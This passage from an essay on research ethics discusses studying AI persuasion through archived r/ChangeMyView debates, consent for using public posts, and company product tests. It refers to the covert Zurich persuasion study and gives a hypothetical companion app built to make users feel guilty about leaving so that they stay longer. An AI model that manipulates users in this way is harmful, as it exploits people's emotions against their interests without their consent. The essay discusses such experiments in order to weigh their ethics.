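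Studying archived discussions preserves the real setting and requires no intervention. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) used language models to code r/ChangeMyView debates for ten rhetorical strategies and to forecast, halfway through a discussion, whether someone would acknowledge a change of mind. Such research can find patterns but, like OpenAI's offline test, it cannot show how the same person would have reacted to a different reply.

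Using public posts without asking the people who wrote them is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the Reddit research it examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Asking users to donate their own histories would provide clearer permission, but donors may differ from other users, and their conversations include people who have not given permission.

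Each method has different limitations, so researchers can combine them. For example, they can use a replica to test whether AI replies change people's minds, and archived debates to see whether the same kinds of argument succeed among people who did not know anyone would study them. If the results match, there is less reason to run a covert experiment.

### Product tests on a company's users

Companies routinely give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results, usually without telling them about the particular test. Many of these tests carry little risk, and asking users to consent to a change as small as a button's colour would not protect anyone. If a company would be justified in giving either version to everyone, comparing the two on some users first seems no worse than guessing which is better, and may prevent a mistake.

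The objection to the Zurich study applies when a company tests a version of its product that exploits users, or that it could not defend if they knew about it. Suppose a company makes half the users of its companion app feel guilty when they say goodbye, to see whether they stay longer. Because the company owns the app, it breaks no other community's rules, but it conceals a risk that users have not accepted and has a financial reason to want the manipulation to work. A company that tests for such manipulation in order to remove it has a better purpose, but it can use volunteers, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

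The Coalition for Independent Technology Research believes that companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under even less oversight than academics face. It gives no count, and outsiders could hardly produce one because companies don't have to publish their tests. The Coalition wants laws requiring both companies and scientists to disclose digital experiments on the public. Disclosing a test afterwards would preserve most of its realism and let users object to the next one. But companies should get consent before running tests that deliberately try to change users' political views or keep distressed people talking.
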